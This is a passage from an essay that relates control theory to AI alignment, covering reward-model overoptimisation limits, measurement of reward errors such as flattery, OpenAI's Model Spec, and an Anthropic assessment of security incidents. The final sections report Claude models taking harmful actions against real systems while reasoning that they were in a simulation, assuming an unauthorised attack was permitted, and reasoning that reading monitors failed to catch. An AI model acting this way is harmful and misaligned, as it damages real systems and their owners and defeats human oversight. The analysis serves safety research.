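If a reward model is only reliable near the base policy, a developer has to decide how far to go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie the answer to the amount of human feedback. They treat the possible answers as draws from a normal distribution of true rewards with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a limit K on relative entropy, the average gain is at most

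σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula can be understood through best-of-n sampling. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 ln n) above the average when n is large, and a policy with budget K can do about as well as choosing the best of e^K answers. But M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, only a fraction p of which suit the prompt, and the developer knows nothing useful about the rest. Once e^K exceeds 2pM, further optimisation selects for the reward model's mistakes.

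The limit K should therefore grow with the logarithm of pM, so ten times as much feedback justifies raising K by 2.3. If p is 0.001, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling from about 2.9σ to 3.6σ.

The MIT team tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation and fitted much better than curves proportional to M or its square root.

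This rule comes closest to what detection error probabilities do for a central bank, since it bases the reasonable level of caution on the amount of data. More data shrinks the opponent's budget in Hansen and Sargent's method, whereas here it enlarges the policy's budget. But the rule assumes normally distributed rewards, and heavy tails would break it. It also assumes that the comparisons reflect the true reward apart from random noise, so more judgements will not help if raters consistently prefer flattery.

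### Measuring how wrong a reward is

An engineer can move a rudder and compare the measured response with the model's prediction. Reward modelling has no accepted equivalent. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough, because Google's 25 reward models were nearly equal on that measure and the policies trained on them still diverged. Disagreement within an ensemble misses errors that all its members share. Gold models allow exact measurement, but only because researchers choose to treat the gold model's scores as the truth.

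Detection error probabilities show why it is hard. Suppose that, in the earlier example with three kinds of answer, the base policy gives the flattering one only once in a million. A developer has 46,000 comparisons, the number that Coste and colleagues used, to find out whether that answer is worth 2 or −2. The chance that none of the 92,000 answers compared is flattering is about 91 per cent, so a test on the data would pick the wrong value 47 per cent of the time. Yet a policy trained with the value 2 and λ at 0.1 would give the flattering answer 18 per cent of the time.

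The data come from the base policy, but the damage happens under the trained one. Engineers face the same problem when they test a loaded ship and then sail it empty. As a similar remedy, developers can collect new comparisons after each round of training, since a hundred answers from the trained policy would contain about 18 flattering ones.

This works only if people can tell that the answers are bad. A badly wrong plant model can make a control loop visibly unstable, but a language model trained on a flawed reward still writes grammatical, confident prose. Google's researchers found the lists and the long summaries by looking for changes by hand, then counted them with simple statistics. A false claim that sounds right to the rater also raises the measured reward, but those checks would not reveal it.

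### Instructions as evidence

Developers have also begun to write doubt about the objective into the guidance for their models. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, revises the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI wants models to go beyond specific instructions and understand the intentions and values behind them, so that they can use judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. An instruction is then a signal of what a person values, ordinarily the clearest one, whereas in the older control problem it was the objective itself.

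Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the Model Spec has a new section on context, which explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should shape a model's view of what someone wants. This is close to Russell's proposal, in which evidence about preferences comes from behaviour as well as commands. OpenAI also keeps firm safety limits. Developers direct the model within those limits, and users direct it within what the developers allow. The limits matter most when the model is entirely wrong about the user's aims, because they do not depend on its view of those aims. Carey made a similar case for a shutdown button.

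The document gives guidance in words, so it has no equivalent of a central bank's penalty parameter to set how much evidence should outweigh an explicit instruction. Worked examples have to show this instead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version much like the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so they teach little about hard cases. Statistical reasoning supports this, because an example cannot help anyone choose between readings of a value if they all give the same answer.

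### Evidence that models discounted

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which concerns doubt about the model. In four security exercises, Anthropic's Claude models had instructions stating that they had no internet access. A configuration error had connected them, and they took harmful actions against real systems. In control terms, the instructions supplied an approximating model, "this is a simulation", and the observations contradicted it.

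Anthropic first attributed the behaviour to the models' belief that everything was simulated, which they stated repeatedly in their written reasoning. After studying it more closely, Anthropic concluded that the reasoning was biased towards that belief. Researchers showed fresh copies of one model, Claude Mythos 5, the same outputs one at a time, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. Another model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real and decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet.

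A decision maker who weighted each possibility by its probability would have stopped much earlier. If an act gains 1 unit in a simulation and does 100 units of harm in the real world, it is worth doing only if the chance that the world is real is below 1 in 101. The agent can reach this conclusion without worst-case design, provided it does not round a small probability down to zero.

But better beliefs might not have been enough. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Several times it wrote that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. Such a plan is robust in the engineer's sense, since it reaches the goal under every model in the set, but it is a bad plan because the goal gave no weight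 to harm. If the goal assigns an act a value of 1 whether the environment is real or simulated, doubt about which it is can't change the decision. Anthropic calls this second fault recklessness.

A third model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack, so it was wrong about what the people who set the task wanted. When the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

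The case also shows a difficulty that engineers never had with the Kalman filter, whose stated uncertainty determines how it acts. A language model's stated belief may not drive its behaviour, and Anthropic now says it should not have inferred so much from what the model wrote. Automated monitors that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted it too.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. Adding more alignment exercises to training also reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, much as varying the strength of the control during training gave Seiler's learned controllers better margins. Anthropic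 is cautious about how far the improvement carries over to the real world, because the new exercise is itself a simulation and the newer models write that it is one before they act.
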